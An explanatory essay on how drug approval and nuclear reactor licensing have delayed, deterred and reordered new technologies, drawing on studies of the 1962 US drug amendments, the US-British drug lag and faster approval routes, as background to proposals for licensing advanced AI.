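# Drug approval and reactor licensing as brakes on new technology, and whether licensing could order what AI invents

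## What a licensing regime does, and how its effect on timing is measured

A licensing regime forbids anyone to sell or operate a product until a regulator has approved it. In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new medicine, and an electricity company needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it can build and run a reactor. Most rich countries have similar agencies. Legislators set them up to protect the public from unsafe products, but the agencies also affect when a technology arrives, and economists and lawyers have argued for half a century about by how much. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence. In *An FDA for AI?*, the Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell (2024) list several proposals to make developers of the most capable AI models obtain a similar licence.

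### Who has to prove what

Governments have other ways to control a risky product. Under liability law, a company may sell what it likes, and anyone the product injures may sue. The injured person must then prove in court that the product caused the harm, and usually also that it was defective or its maker careless. Under product standards, a government specifies what a product must achieve, such as how well a car must protect its passengers in a crash, and companies may sell anything that complies. American carmakers certify their own models, and officials who suspect a breach must prove it, normally after the cars are on the road. Under a ban, the merits of an individual product are irrelevant, and anyone who wants to sell it must persuade lawmakers to lift the ban.

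Licensing requires the applicant to prove the case for a product before the first sale. This matters most when the evidence is thin, because liability or standards would let a doubtful product stay on the market until somebody proved the case against it. The drug statute, in GovInfo's text of *§ 355. New drugs*, prohibits anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application.

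Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which the regulator both requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. A regulator can hold a veto without requiring tests. For example, a city that caps the number of taxi permits can refuse an applicant without learning anything about taxis. Under approval regulation, the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company would have settled for, so the company tests more than it otherwise would and uses the regulator's methods. Most of the regime's cost therefore comes from the experiments before the decision rather than from the decision itself.

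These instruments coexist. A drug company with an FDA approval in hand still has to follow manufacturing standards and can still face lawsuits.

### The stages of drug approval

Drug approval is the best-known example of staged approval, in which a company must present evidence from one step to get permission for the next. The table takes figures from the FDA's *Step 3* and *Step 4*, two pages of a guide for patients, and longer time spans from the FDA's *Drug Approval*, a teaching case about a fictional company.

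| Stage | Who or what is involved | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Tens of thousands of candidate compounds | 3 to 6 years | Very few |
| Investigational new drug application (IND) | Animal data, manufacturing details, trial plans | 30 days | Most |
| Phase 1 trial | 20 to 100 people, often healthy | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 trial | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
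| Phase 3 trial | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |
| Review of the full application | All data from the earlier stages | 6 to 10 months | No figure |
| Monitoring after sale | Everyone who takes the drug | As long as it is on the market | |

The IND is legally an exemption. A company may not ship an unapproved drug across state lines, so it must ask the FDA to waive that rule before it can supply trial doctors in several states. If the agency raises no objection within 30 days, the trial can begin. If the agency sees an unreasonable risk to the volunteers, it imposes a clinical hold, which the FDA describes as rare. An institutional review board, a panel that oversees research on people, must also agree to the trial.

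Phase 1 establishes how much of the drug a body can tolerate. Phase 2 tests for side effects and early signs of benefit in patients, but is too small to show whether the drug works. Phase 3 is meant to show that. Multiplying the shares in the table, taken at face value, gives six or seven successes for every hundred drugs that enter human trials.

The company then files a new drug application, which contains everything it has learned. Reviewers in each discipline examine their part of it, inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data, and a senior official decides. The agency can also tell the company to do more studies. The review takes much less time than the trials. "It's the clinical trials that take so long", said Sandra Kweder, then deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, on an older FDA page. The teaching case puts the trials at six to seven years and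 the review at six to twelve months.

The FDA long said it expected two large controlled trials before approving a drug. In February 2026, two of its top officials announced that one would become the default (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Practice had already changed by then. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 onwards the most common number of studies behind a new approval was one.

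Testing continues after approval because no trial of feasible size can detect every side effect. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a phase 3 trial in which 3,000 people take the drug has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. FDA's *Step 5* describes safety as becoming clear over months and years of use, and the agency can add warnings or take a drug off the market. It has more trouble getting companies to finish the studies they promised. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Moore and Furberg, which found that for drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 such commitments five years later.

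### The stages of a reactor licence

All the American reactors that ran before the 2020s went through two-step licensing, with one permit to build and a separate licence to operate. A company first submits a preliminary design, a safety analysis that covers hypothetical accidents, and an assessment of the site and the environmental effects. NRC staff review these, an independent committee of experts reviews them again, and a three-member board holds a public hearing, as the law requires. If the application succeeds, the company receives a construction permit. According to NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, engineers work out the final design during construction, and the company then applies for the operating licence based on that design.

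By the time of the final licensing decision, a drug maker has paid for years of trials, whereas a reactor's owner has built an entire power station. If approval is refused or delayed, the owner pays interest on a station that sells no electricity. The NRC created a combined licence in 1989 partly to reduce that risk, and its rulemaking under a 2025 executive order is now changing the procedures again.

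### Delay, deterrence and reordering

Such a regime can affect the timing of technology in three ways, which people often run together under the word "delay".

Delay in the strict sense means that a product still arrives, but later than it would have without the licence requirement. Suppose a company could have sold a drug for hearing loss in 2030, but the extra trials and the review push the launch to 2034. The licence requirement has then delayed the drug by four years.

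Deterrence means nobody develops or submits the product at all. Suppose a small firm finds a promising compound for a disease that affects 2,000 people, calculates that trials would cost $200 million and sales would bring in $150 million, and drops the compound. The firm never files an application, so the case doesn't appear in the regulator's records.

Licensing reorders two technologies when it changes which one reaches use first. Suppose a malaria pill would be ready in 2030 and a mosquito-killing lamp in 2032. If the pill needs a licence that takes five years and the lamp needs none, the lamp comes first by three years. If both need a five-year licence, both arrive late but in the original order, so even a very slow regime may reorder nothing. The order changes only if licensing delays the earlier technology more than the later one, and the difference between the two delays is larger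 than the original gap.

Sequencing is deliberate reordering, so that protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. The case for it comes from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called differential technological development in 2002, which means slowing down technologies that raise the risk of catastrophe and speeding up those that lower it. The idea is attractive because it may be possible to change when one technology arrives relative to another, even where stopping it for good is hopeless. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into a policy principle in 2022. They distinguish safety technologies, which make a dangerous technology itself less hazardous, from defensive technologies, which protect people from its effects, and substitutes, which do the same job at lower risk. A vaccine, for example, is a defensive technology, and sequencing would aim to have it ready before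 anyone can build the virus it protects against. Licensing looks like a tool for this because it can hold one product back and let another through, but a licence requirement does not by itself make anyone invent the vaccine.

### The two errors

A regulator can err by approving a bad product or by withholding a good one. Given the same evidence, a stricter standard means fewer bad approvals but more good products withheld. Only better evidence reduces both errors, and it takes time to collect. In the meantime, patients go without the good drugs as well as the bad ones.

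The second error is much harder to see. When an approved drug damages people's livers, the patients can be identified, their doctors report the cases, and lawyers and a hearing in Congress soon follow. If a heart drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and the regulator takes two years longer than necessary to approve it, 2,000 people die whom the drug would have saved. Nobody can tell which patients they were, and their families have no reason to think about the regulator. If the company gave up on the drug early, nobody learns that it worked. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

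This asymmetry has limits. Patients who know of a promising drug, from its trials or from a country where doctors already prescribe it, can protest loudly about the delay. Harm from an approved drug can also go unnoticed for years if it takes the form of a common illness, such as a few extra heart attacks among elderly people already at risk.

### Four ways to estimate what would have happened

The delay caused by a licence requirement is the time between when a product would have arrived without the requirement and when it did arrive. Only the second date is on record. Researchers can't use the whole deployment gap, the time between a working invention and its general use, as the delay, because factories, prices and the habits of doctors or engineers account for part of it. They have to estimate the missing date, usually by one of four comparisons.

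The simplest way to measure a licensing law's effect on timing is to count new products before and after the law changed. The standard example is the 1962 amendments to the US drug law, which required companies to prove that their drugs worked. If fewer new drugs appear afterwards, the law may be the reason, but so may anything else that happened in those years, such as rising research costs or a shortage of easy discoveries. We also can't learn much from a count about whether the missing drugs would have been any good.

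Comparing countries avoids some of these problems, because science and the state of the world economy are much the same in both. If a medicine reaches British patients in one year and American patients three years later, the three years are the drug lag. But the lag also depends on where companies choose to apply first, and they consider prices and market size as well as the regulator. The comparison country also has its own regulator, so the lag measures the difference between two regimes rather than the effect of having one. It also misses deterrence almost entirely. If a company abandons a drug because of the largest market's requirements, the drug is missing everywhere and the comparison shows no lag.

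A researcher can also compare products within one country that need a licence with products that do not, such as medicines with dietary supplements. This comparison suffers from selection bias because lawmakers tend to require licences for products that are riskier and harder to develop, which would have been slower to arrive even without licensing. Investors may also move their money from the licensed field to the unlicensed one, which slows the first and speeds up the second, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of licensing.

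The last method breaks down where the time went in individual projects, which a simple count of reactors cannot show. Cohen, in *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, did this for American reactors in 1979. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months for applications made in 1966 to 37.7 months for those made in 1970. Cohen went through the cases and found that the time went mainly on real questions of safety and environmental protection that the agency's staff had not yet resolved. Many in the industry blamed opponents who exploited the hearings, but Cohen found that such manoeuvres mostly failed.

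The share of a drug's development time attributed to licensing depends heavily on which stages the researcher counts. FDA's official review time covers only the final application, although the agency's reviewers are involved from the IND onwards. By that measure, licensing accounts for less than a year out of ten or more. If every clinical trial counts as licensing, it accounts for most of the total. Both figures are wrong as estimates of delay, since a company with no regulator to satisfy would still run some trials, if only to persuade doctors and avoid lawsuits. The actual delay is the time spent waiting for the regulator plus the time spent on testing done only because the regulator requires it, and nobody observes that extra testing separately.

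A breakdown also omits projects that never entered licensing. Cohen reported that a nuclear plant took ten to twelve years from order to operation, a period over which a utility could hardly forecast electricity demand, and argued that long and unpredictable licensing made utilities less willing to order one. Some presumably ordered coal plants instead. Projects that began licensing and dropped out are hard to interpret too. By the early 2000s the NRC and its predecessor had issued 126 operating licences, while about 100 other plants had started the licensing process and never completed it, "for various reasons". The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of a month's delay at about a third of one per cent of construction cost, Cohen's estimate was more than twice that, and a RAND Corporation study expressed doubt that permit time had much effect on costs. By the first two estimates, the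 rise in waiting time between 1966 and 1970 would have added roughly 8% or 16% to the price of a plant.

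## The 1962 US drug law and the fall in new medicines

Since 1938, American companies have had to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it. Congress made that rule after a poisonous preparation of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, killed patients in 1937. Under the original rule, a company could start selling if the FDA took no action against its application within 60 days.

Under this law the FDA kept out thalidomide, a sleeping pill that caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, held the drug back, and news reports about her role built public support for stricter regulation, according to *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development*. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress, but he had designed it largely to lower prices, and it lacked support.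 According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, Congress then removed most of the provisions on price competition, emphasized safety and efficacy, and passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962.

The amendments required companies to submit scientific evidence that a new drug was effective as well as safe. They also gave the FDA power over advertising claims and control over human trials. Previously, a company could send an experimental drug to any qualified investigator as long as the label said it was experimental. Now it had to file an investigational new drug application (IND) first. Congress also in effect abolished automatic approval, so a company had to wait if the FDA did not respond. The average approval time rose from seven months before the amendments to 27 months from 1967 on, according to admittedly crude figures in Grabowski,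 Vernon and Thomas (1978), *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*.

The requirement to prove efficacy had little to do with thalidomide, which worked but was dangerous. The clinical pharmacologists Wardell and Lasagna (1975) argued in *Regulation and Drug Development* that none of the new requirements would have prevented a similar disaster. The law's benefits therefore have to come mostly from keeping out drugs that don't work.

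### Peltzman's estimate of the missing drugs

The number of new medicines dropped almost immediately. From 1957 to 1961, companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (medicines whose active ingredient nobody had marketed before) in the United States. They introduced 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of this fall. He assumed that companies bring out more new drugs, after a lag, when doctors write more prescriptions and patients spend more on doctors. He fitted this relationship to data from 1948 to 1962, used it to predict how many new drugs would have appeared afterwards without the amendments, and treated the gap between the predicted and actual numbers as the amendments' effect. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) gives the estimate as a fall from 41 new chemical entities a year to 16. Peltzman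 also found that American introductions of new drugs fell by 54% relative to British ones.

His model leaves out the supply of scientific ideas and the cost of research. If discoveries became harder to make in the 1960s, his estimate of regulation's effect includes the resulting drop in new drugs. The figure of 25 missing drugs a year is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a central estimate.

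The law was meant to keep out useless drugs, so the fall in numbers would be no loss if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman checked this with ratings from three groups of experts: hospitals, panels that advised state welfare agencies, and the American Medical Association's Council on Drugs. By these ratings, fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. If the law had stopped only the ineffective drugs, it would have removed about four of the 41 a year. Peltzman also found that sales of new drugs held up no better over time once the FDA was certifying efficacy. If doctors had been mistakenly prescribing worthless drugs before 1962, sales of new drugs should have collapsed as experience accumulated, and should have held up better after the law.

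This is good evidence about new active ingredients, but many of the doubtful products on the American market fell outside that category. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed older medicines for the FDA and rated 369 products ineffective, among them combinations of existing drugs. A count of new chemical entities excludes combinations, so it also misses any benefit to patients from their removal.

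Peltzman then compared what consumers gained from fewer ineffective drugs with what they lost from missing effective ones. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on all prescriptions, or $250 million to $350 million a year at the time. This average is a poor guide to the harm from delaying a rare, very important drug. In a separate calculation, Peltzman estimated that a two-year delay to the first effective tuberculosis drugs would have caused 13,000 American deaths.

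### Britain as a control

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the US with Britain to try to separate the law's effect from everything else that changed in the 1960s. British companies drew on the same science and had experienced thalidomide more directly, but British regulation was much lighter. Britain had no safety review before sale until 1963. From then until 1971, a committee reviewed safety but did not require formal proof of efficacy.

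Grabowski and colleagues measured research productivity as the number of new chemical entities that companies discovered and introduced in a country, divided by their research spending there about five years earlier.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

*New chemical entities per million dollars of research spending, in 1963 prices.*

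Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Something clearly lowered it in both countries, and something else lowered it further in America. The American figure also dropped by three-quarters almost immediately, while the British one fell more steadily. A shortage of good ideas for drugs is unlikely to develop within a year or two, so it probably doesn't explain the sudden American drop.

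To estimate the law's effect, the economists assumed that without it American productivity would have declined at the British rate, about 15% a year. They then estimated how much further it fell after the amendments, and concluded that the law multiplied the cost of each new drug by about 2.3. When they used the FDA's lengthening approval times instead of a simple before-and-after comparison, the multiple was about 1.9, and other versions of the model gave results between 1.8 and 2.3. By these estimates, the law accounted for more than a third of the total rise in cost per drug, measured on a logarithmic scale. For example, a sixfold rise is roughly a 2.3-fold rise from regulation multiplied by a 2.6-fold rise from everything else.

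The study used assumptions chosen to understate the law's effect. It attributed none of the British decline to regulation, although Britain had tightened its rules in 1963 and British companies hoping to sell in America had to meet American requirements. Without the British restriction, the study's model put the underlying decline at about 9% a year rather than 15%, so the law would account for more of the fall. However, the study had only two years of British data from before 1962, so the threefold figure depends on whether those years were typical.

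### Beta-blockers and the drug lag

While economists were counting new drugs, William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, wanted to know which ones American patients were missing. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, Wardell (1973) compared the drugs introduced in each country from 1962 to 1971. He and Lasagna reported the full results in their book. Across nine areas of medicine, 180 new drugs reached at least one of the two countries. By the end of 1971, 82 were on sale in both, 77 were available only in Britain, and 21 were available only in the United States. Of the 82 sold in both, 43 had reached Britain first, by an average of 2.8 years, 25 had reached the United States first, by an average of 2.4 years, and 14 had reached both in the same year.

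The 82 drugs sold in both countries reached Britain only about nine months earlier on average, counting those that reached the United States first. That average understates the American lag, because the slowest drugs still weren't on sale in the United States when the count ended. One of these was the asthma drug metaproterenol, which went on sale in Britain in 1962 and in the United States in 1973.

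Beta-blockers, which reduce the effect of adrenaline on the heart, are an example of how such a lag could build up over several years. Propranolol went on sale in Britain in 1965, and doctors there came to use it for angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart), high blood pressure and irregular heartbeat. It reached the United States in 1968, but the FDA approved it only for certain irregular heartbeats and two rarer conditions. The FDA approved it for angina in 1973, but in 1975 had still not approved it for high blood pressure, by far the most common of these conditions.

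Doctors could legally prescribe propranolol for angina before 1973, and the American Medical Association's drug guide recommended it in 1971. But a doctor who did so was in a weaker position if a patient sued, and the manufacturer could not supply instructions for the unapproved use. The delay for angina patients was therefore between three and eight years, depending on how willing their doctor was to prescribe the drug before it was approved for angina.

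By mid-1975, companies abroad had introduced nearly a dozen newer beta-blockers, some of them suitable for patients with asthma or heart failure who couldn't take propranolol. None was on sale in the United States. Large American trials had stopped for a time because the drugs were suspected of causing tumours in one strain of mouse. Wardell and Lasagna thought the halt absurd, because far more people abroad were already taking the drugs than the number of mice researchers could ever test.

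Both sides cited practolol, one of the newer drugs, as evidence. It went on sale in Britain in 1970 but turned out to damage the skin, eyes and abdominal tissue, seriously in a few patients, and its manufacturer stopped promoting it. The FDA said this showed that the lag had protected Americans. Wardell (1979), in *More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, replied that if doctors used practolol optimally after heart attacks, it would save at least 10,000 American lives a year. Doctors rarely use any drug optimally, so the real number would have been lower, but even a much lower number could have outweighed the harm.

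Britain suffered more harm from new drugs than the United States did, since it had more of them, but neither country kept good enough records to show how much more. Wardell and Lasagna looked instead at New Zealand, which admitted drugs in much the same pattern as Britain and had the best reporting of side effects in the world. Its doctors reported 93 deaths associated with drug reactions in the four years to March 1972. A new drug was the only plausible cause in just 6.5% of them. Most of the deaths involved well-known dangers of old drugs.

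The lag persisted after Wardell's first count. *The drug lag*, an update published in 1989, found that Britain was first with 114 new drugs from 1977 to 1987 and the United States with 41. A Tufts University study, summarised by Econlib, found that 72% of the drugs approved in the United States in 1985 and 1986 had been available abroad, on average 5.5 years earlier. This comparison is harsher on the United States than one with Britain alone, because a drug counted if it was available in any other country. The gap closed after Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers.

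### Other explanations for the fall

American drug research was already becoming less productive before 1962. In the regressions by Grabowski and colleagues, productivity fell by about 10% a year between 1954 and 1960, although that estimate is imprecise. At that rate, it would have roughly halved between 1960–61 and the late 1960s even without the 1962 law. Research spending was growing fast, so the decline didn't show in the number of new drugs. At the end of the 1950s, companies were introducing a record number of new chemical entities, more than 50 a year, so any comparison that starts there makes the 1960s look especially bad.

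The FDA's explanation for the fall was that the easy discoveries had already been made. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, told Congress in the 1970s that medicine already had antibiotics, diuretics, tranquillisers and drugs for high blood pressure, and that new ones were bound to be harder to find. He added that introductions had also fallen in England, France and Germany. Wardell called this "knowledge exhaustion" idea preposterous when pharmacology was advancing so quickly. This is a weak objection, because researchers can learn a great deal about biology while the next drug becomes more expensive to develop.

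There is better evidence both for and against blaming the law. In 1972 the economist Martin Baily tried to measure directly how far companies had exhausted their research opportunities, using the number of drugs introduced over the preceding years. He found that both exhaustion and regulation mattered. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, his measure of exhaustion no longer explained anything. The European decline also came partly from American laboratories supplying fewer new drugs. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon (1977) found that the number of drugs from American laboratories that went on sale in Britain fell from 57 in 1960–62 to 21 in 1969–71. But productivity fell threefold even for drugs that British laboratories had discovered, and it's hard to blame an American law for most of that. Research probably did become harder,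 and by the cautious estimates this and other non-regulatory causes mattered more than the law.

Schmidt also argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, and that only minor variants had disappeared. There was no agreed list of important drugs to check this against, but Grabowski and colleagues reported that most lists by academics showed a clear decline, as did at least one earlier ranking by the FDA itself. Sales figures don't clearly support Schmidt either. New drugs' share of total drug sales fell from 20% for those of 1957–61 to 5.5% for those of 1967–71, a slightly larger percentage fall than in the number of new drugs. Average sales per new drug in its first three years rose from $1.7 million a year to $3.2 million between the same periods, so the drugs that disappeared may have been the small sellers, but the whole market was also growing.

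Even a minor variant of an existing drug can be worth having. Wardell gave the example of two drugs that each help half of all patients. If they help different halves, a country with both can treat everyone, although a trial comparing them would show no average difference.

The thalidomide scare may itself have changed behaviour. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that doctors became warier of new drugs and companies more afraid for their reputations, and that fewer adventurous drugs would have entered trials even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". This is a serious problem for any before-and-after comparison, because the scare and the law arrived together. It is less of a problem for the comparison with Britain, where thalidomide had been on sale and the scare should have been at least as strong. An executive at the drug company Eli Lilly thought firms would have adopted better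 safety testing even without the law. This too is less of a problem for the comparison with Britain, because British firms had access to the same tests.

The remaining complication is Britain's own regulation, which began with safety reviews in 1963. Grabowski and colleagues found no statistically significant break in British productivity at that point. This is weak reassurance, because they had only eleven years of data and could not distinguish one version of their estimate, a drop of about 30%, from zero. If the reviews did lower British productivity, the American law did more damage than the comparison implies. In 1971 Britain also began to require proof of efficacy. British productivity more than halved between 1966–70 and 1970–74, while American productivity fell by about a quarter. This also points towards regulation as a cause, but the timing is only suggestive because the later period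 begins before the new rules did.

### Mulligan's return to Peltzman's method

Mulligan, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied how to value products that regulation keeps off the market when nobody knows how good they would have been. He did not re-run Peltzman's forecast for the 1960s, so his paper can't settle how much of the fall in new medicines was due to the law.

The cost of an approval barrier is easier to see with generic drugs. A generic is a copy of a medicine that patients have taken for years, so requiring approval protects hardly anyone from an ineffective product. Congress and the FDA eased generic approvals in 2017, and the number rose from 54 a month over the previous two years to 73 a month over the next two. Prescription prices, which had been rising faster than inflation, began to fall behind it. Cheaper copies also reduce the profit from inventing the original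 drug. Mulligan's model allows for this, and he found that consumers' gains outweighed the cost. He put the net benefit from 2012 to 2020 at about 1% of what a drug earns before its patent expires. That is probably less than the loss Peltzman had attributed to the 1962 law, which was about 8% of industry revenue.

The size of that benefit depends on how drug companies compete in the model and on the assumption that patents already had the ideal length. The price figures also only partly fit the explanation, because prices fell fastest after 2019, when approvals had slowed again. Changes in enrolment in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, may also have affected prices.

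Mulligan's more important addition to the method is to consider what people do while they wait for a new drug. Peltzman asked experts whether the drugs on sale were effective, but patients who can't get a new drug may instead use something worse than anything the FDA would have rejected. Mulligan's main example is the wait for Covid-19 vaccines, but the same problem had already arisen with sleeping pills in the 1960s. British doctors could prescribe nitrazepam from 1965, and overdoses of it were very rarely fatal. The United States had no comparable sleeping pill until 1971, and Americans went on taking barbiturates and other older sedatives. Wardell and Lasagna estimated that accidental poisoning with such drugs killed at least 3,700 Americans over five years, and that a safer pill could have prevented about a third of the deaths. They assumed that officials would also have encouraged doctors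 to switch, so the licence requirement was only part of the cause.

### Delay, deterrence and reordering

The evidence for delay is strong. Average approval time rose by 20 months in the five years after the amendments. Review was still slow in 1980, when GAO's *FDA Drug Approval*, a report by Congress's audit agency, put the average at 20 months, of which the FDA accounted for 17 and the companies for three. These figures exclude any time the law added to trials by requiring companies to test efficacy before applying. A typical drug that reached Britain first arrived in the United States two to three years later, and a minority took much longer. Companies were responsible for some of that delay because they chose where to apply first.

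The law probably did more harm by deterring drug development than by delaying approvals, but the estimates for deterrence are much less precise. If the law doubled the cost of a new drug, a given research budget produced half as many. Higher costs also reduced the number of companies that could afford to develop drugs. Grabowski and Vernon found that 51 firms introduced at least one new chemical entity in 1957–61, 34 in 1962–66 and 23 in 1967–71. In 1967–71, the four largest firms accounted for almost half of the sales of new drugs, twice their earlier share. Only the bigger companies had foreign operations where they could test and sell a drug while waiting for the FDA.

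Wardell described one deterred project in detail. In 1969 the drug company Squibb proposed a trial of whether ordinary doses of aspirin would prevent heart attacks in people who had already had one. The FDA repeatedly asked for more data and animal studies, requested all the world's literature on aspirin, and threatened to close down Squibb's entire clinical research programme. Squibb gave up, and five years later the National Institutes of Health began a $16 million trial of the same question at public expense. Wardell was a fierce critic of the agency and blamed a single reviewer for the episode, so it may not have been typical.

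The best-documented change in the order of drug introductions is in which country got a drug first. In 1960–62, 57 American discoveries went on sale in Britain, and only six of them had not reached American patients by the year of their British launch. In 1972–74, 18 of 28 had not. These figures don't show whether the order in which different drugs arrived also changed.

That order also changed, at least in some cases. Metaproterenol reached Britain three years before propranolol but reached the United States five years after it. Among drugs for infections, Britain got co-trimoxazole in 1968 and spectinomycin in 1973, while the United States got spectinomycin in 1971 and co-trimoxazole in 1973. These pairs don't prove that licensing caused the reversal, since companies may have applied in a different order. Still, the lag differed consistently between types of medicine. From 1977 to 1987,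 Britain's lead was 5.1 years for respiratory drugs, 3.2 years for heart drugs and 0.8 years for drugs against infections. Grabowski and colleagues suggested this was because proving that an antibiotic works is presumably much easier than proving that a heart drug does.

If they were right, American licensing moved drugs forward according to how easy they were to test. It did little to favour the drugs patients most needed. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration's Efforts to Speed Up the Drug Review Process* reported that review took almost as long for important drugs as for less important ones.

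## Faster routes through drug approval, and which drugs they moved forward

Since 1983, Congress and the FDA have created several faster routes through drug approval, each favouring some drugs over others. A few raise the income a company can expect from a drug. Others shorten the trials, or shorten only the review that follows them.

| Route | Began | What it changes | Which drugs benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
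| Orphan Drug Act | 1983 | Tax credit for trials, seven years of protection from copies | Those for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans |
| Accelerated approval | 1992 | A substitute measure of benefit is enough for approval | Those for serious diseases with poor treatments |
| User fees | 1992 | More reviewers, and deadlines for decisions | All new drugs |
| Priority review | 1992, in its present form | A six-month review goal instead of ten | Those the FDA expects to improve on existing treatment |
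| Tradable voucher | 2007 | Priority review for a second drug | Whichever drug the voucher's buyer chooses |
| National priority voucher | 2025 | A target of one to two months for review | Those that fit the government's priorities |

Important drugs were already reaching the market faster before most of these routes existed. Dranove and Meltzer (1994), in *Do Important Drugs Reach the Market Sooner?*, measured the time from a drug's first patent application to its American approval. They judged importance partly by how often textbooks, medical journals and later patents cited the drug, and found that more important drugs took less time. This is compatible with GAO's finding that the review itself was barely faster for important drugs, because the time since the patent application includes the years of testing, when a company can put more money and staff into a promising compound.

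### Rare diseases

Trials for a rare disease can be nearly as expensive as trials for a common one, but far fewer patients will pay for the drug. The Orphan Drug Act makes such drugs more profitable. It gives the company a tax credit, originally worth half the cost of its clinical trials and now a quarter. For seven years after approval, the FDA cannot approve the same drug from a competitor for the same disease. The company still has to prove that the drug works, so the act does much more to encourage companies to develop these drugs than to speed up their approval.

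In *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008), the economist Wesley Yin counted new clinical trials for rare diseases before and after the Orphan Drug Act. The number rose and stayed higher for the more common of these diseases, but the increase was temporary for the rarest. The act therefore brought forward the rare-disease drugs that were already closest to being profitable, because a tax credit can make a nearly profitable drug worth developing but does little for a drug with almost no buyers.

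### AIDS and substitute measures of benefit

In the late 1980s, people with AIDS were dying before companies could complete ordinary trials, and activists lobbied the FDA aggressively and protested outside its headquarters. The agency responded with special programmes for AIDS drugs. In 1991 it approved didanosine largely on evidence that it raised patients' counts of a type of immune cell, without waiting for proof that it extended their lives.

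A measurement of this kind is called a surrogate endpoint. Researchers expect it to predict an outcome that matters to the patient, even though the measurement itself does not. In 1992 the FDA made approval on surrogate evidence a general route, called accelerated approval, for drugs against serious diseases. The company can start selling the drug but must then run a confirmatory trial.

This can save years, whereas a faster review saves months. The leukaemia drug imatinib is the usual success story. The FDA approved it in 2001 based on blood counts. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) notes that the later fall in deaths is visible in national cancer statistics.

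Surrogates can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo. Removing a drug that fails its confirmatory trial can also take years. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, and the agency withdrew the approval in 2023. By then, Congress had given the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

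### How waiting for survival data steers cancer research

In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) asked whether the length of trials affects which cancer drugs companies try to develop. They began with two trials of prostate cancer treatments. One enrolled men whose cancer had spread, and researchers reported longer survival after a median follow-up of about a year. The other enrolled men with cancer confined to the prostate and needed about nine years of follow-up. A company paid for the first trial and the US government paid for the second.

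The difference matters to a company because a patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before they start trials in people. A drug that reaches the market 5 years after filing has 15 years of protected sales, while one that takes 15 years has only 5. The slower drug may be a worse investment even if it saves more years of life. Managers or shareholders who care too much about early profits would make the problem worse.

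The economists then collected survival rates and trial counts for each type and stage of cancer. Between 1973 and 2011, researchers registered about 17,000 trials for recurrent cancers, where patients have the worst prospects, about 12,000 for cancers that had spread, about 6,000 for cancers that had not, and about 500 for cancer prevention. On average, cancers with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher received about 9% less research.

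This correlation could also arise because late-stage cancer may be easier to study, or because dying patients may be more willing to try an experimental drug. Two comparisons make those explanations less likely. The bias towards short trials was stronger in privately funded research than in publicly funded research, although the biology is the same for both. Blood cancers, for which the FDA has long accepted blood and bone-marrow tests as surrogates, also attracted more trials than other cancers with similar survival. Prevention fits the same pattern, since all six drugs that the FDA had approved for preventing cancer had relied either on surrogates or on publicly funded trials.

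Budish and colleagues used the blood cancers to predict how much more research other cancers would have attracted if companies had not had to wait for survival data. They then used the past relationship between research and survival to estimate how much longer patients would have lived. For Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone, they estimated a loss of about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year.

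The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. The conversion assumes that the missing trials would have been about as productive as the ones companies ran, which nobody can check. Blood cancers may also be unusual, because a blood test shows the disease itself fairly directly. A surrogate for early breast or lung cancer would be harder to find.

Licensing is only part of the cause. Patent law also matters, because if patents ran from the date of approval, a long trial would delay a drug but cost the company much less of its protected income. Doctors would also want some survival data even if the FDA did not require it. Still, this is the clearest case of a rule about evidence influencing what companies invent. Drugs for late-stage cancer arrived first, and many drugs for early cancer and prevention were probably never attempted. This is a very large change in the order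 of drug development compared with the few months at stake in a review.

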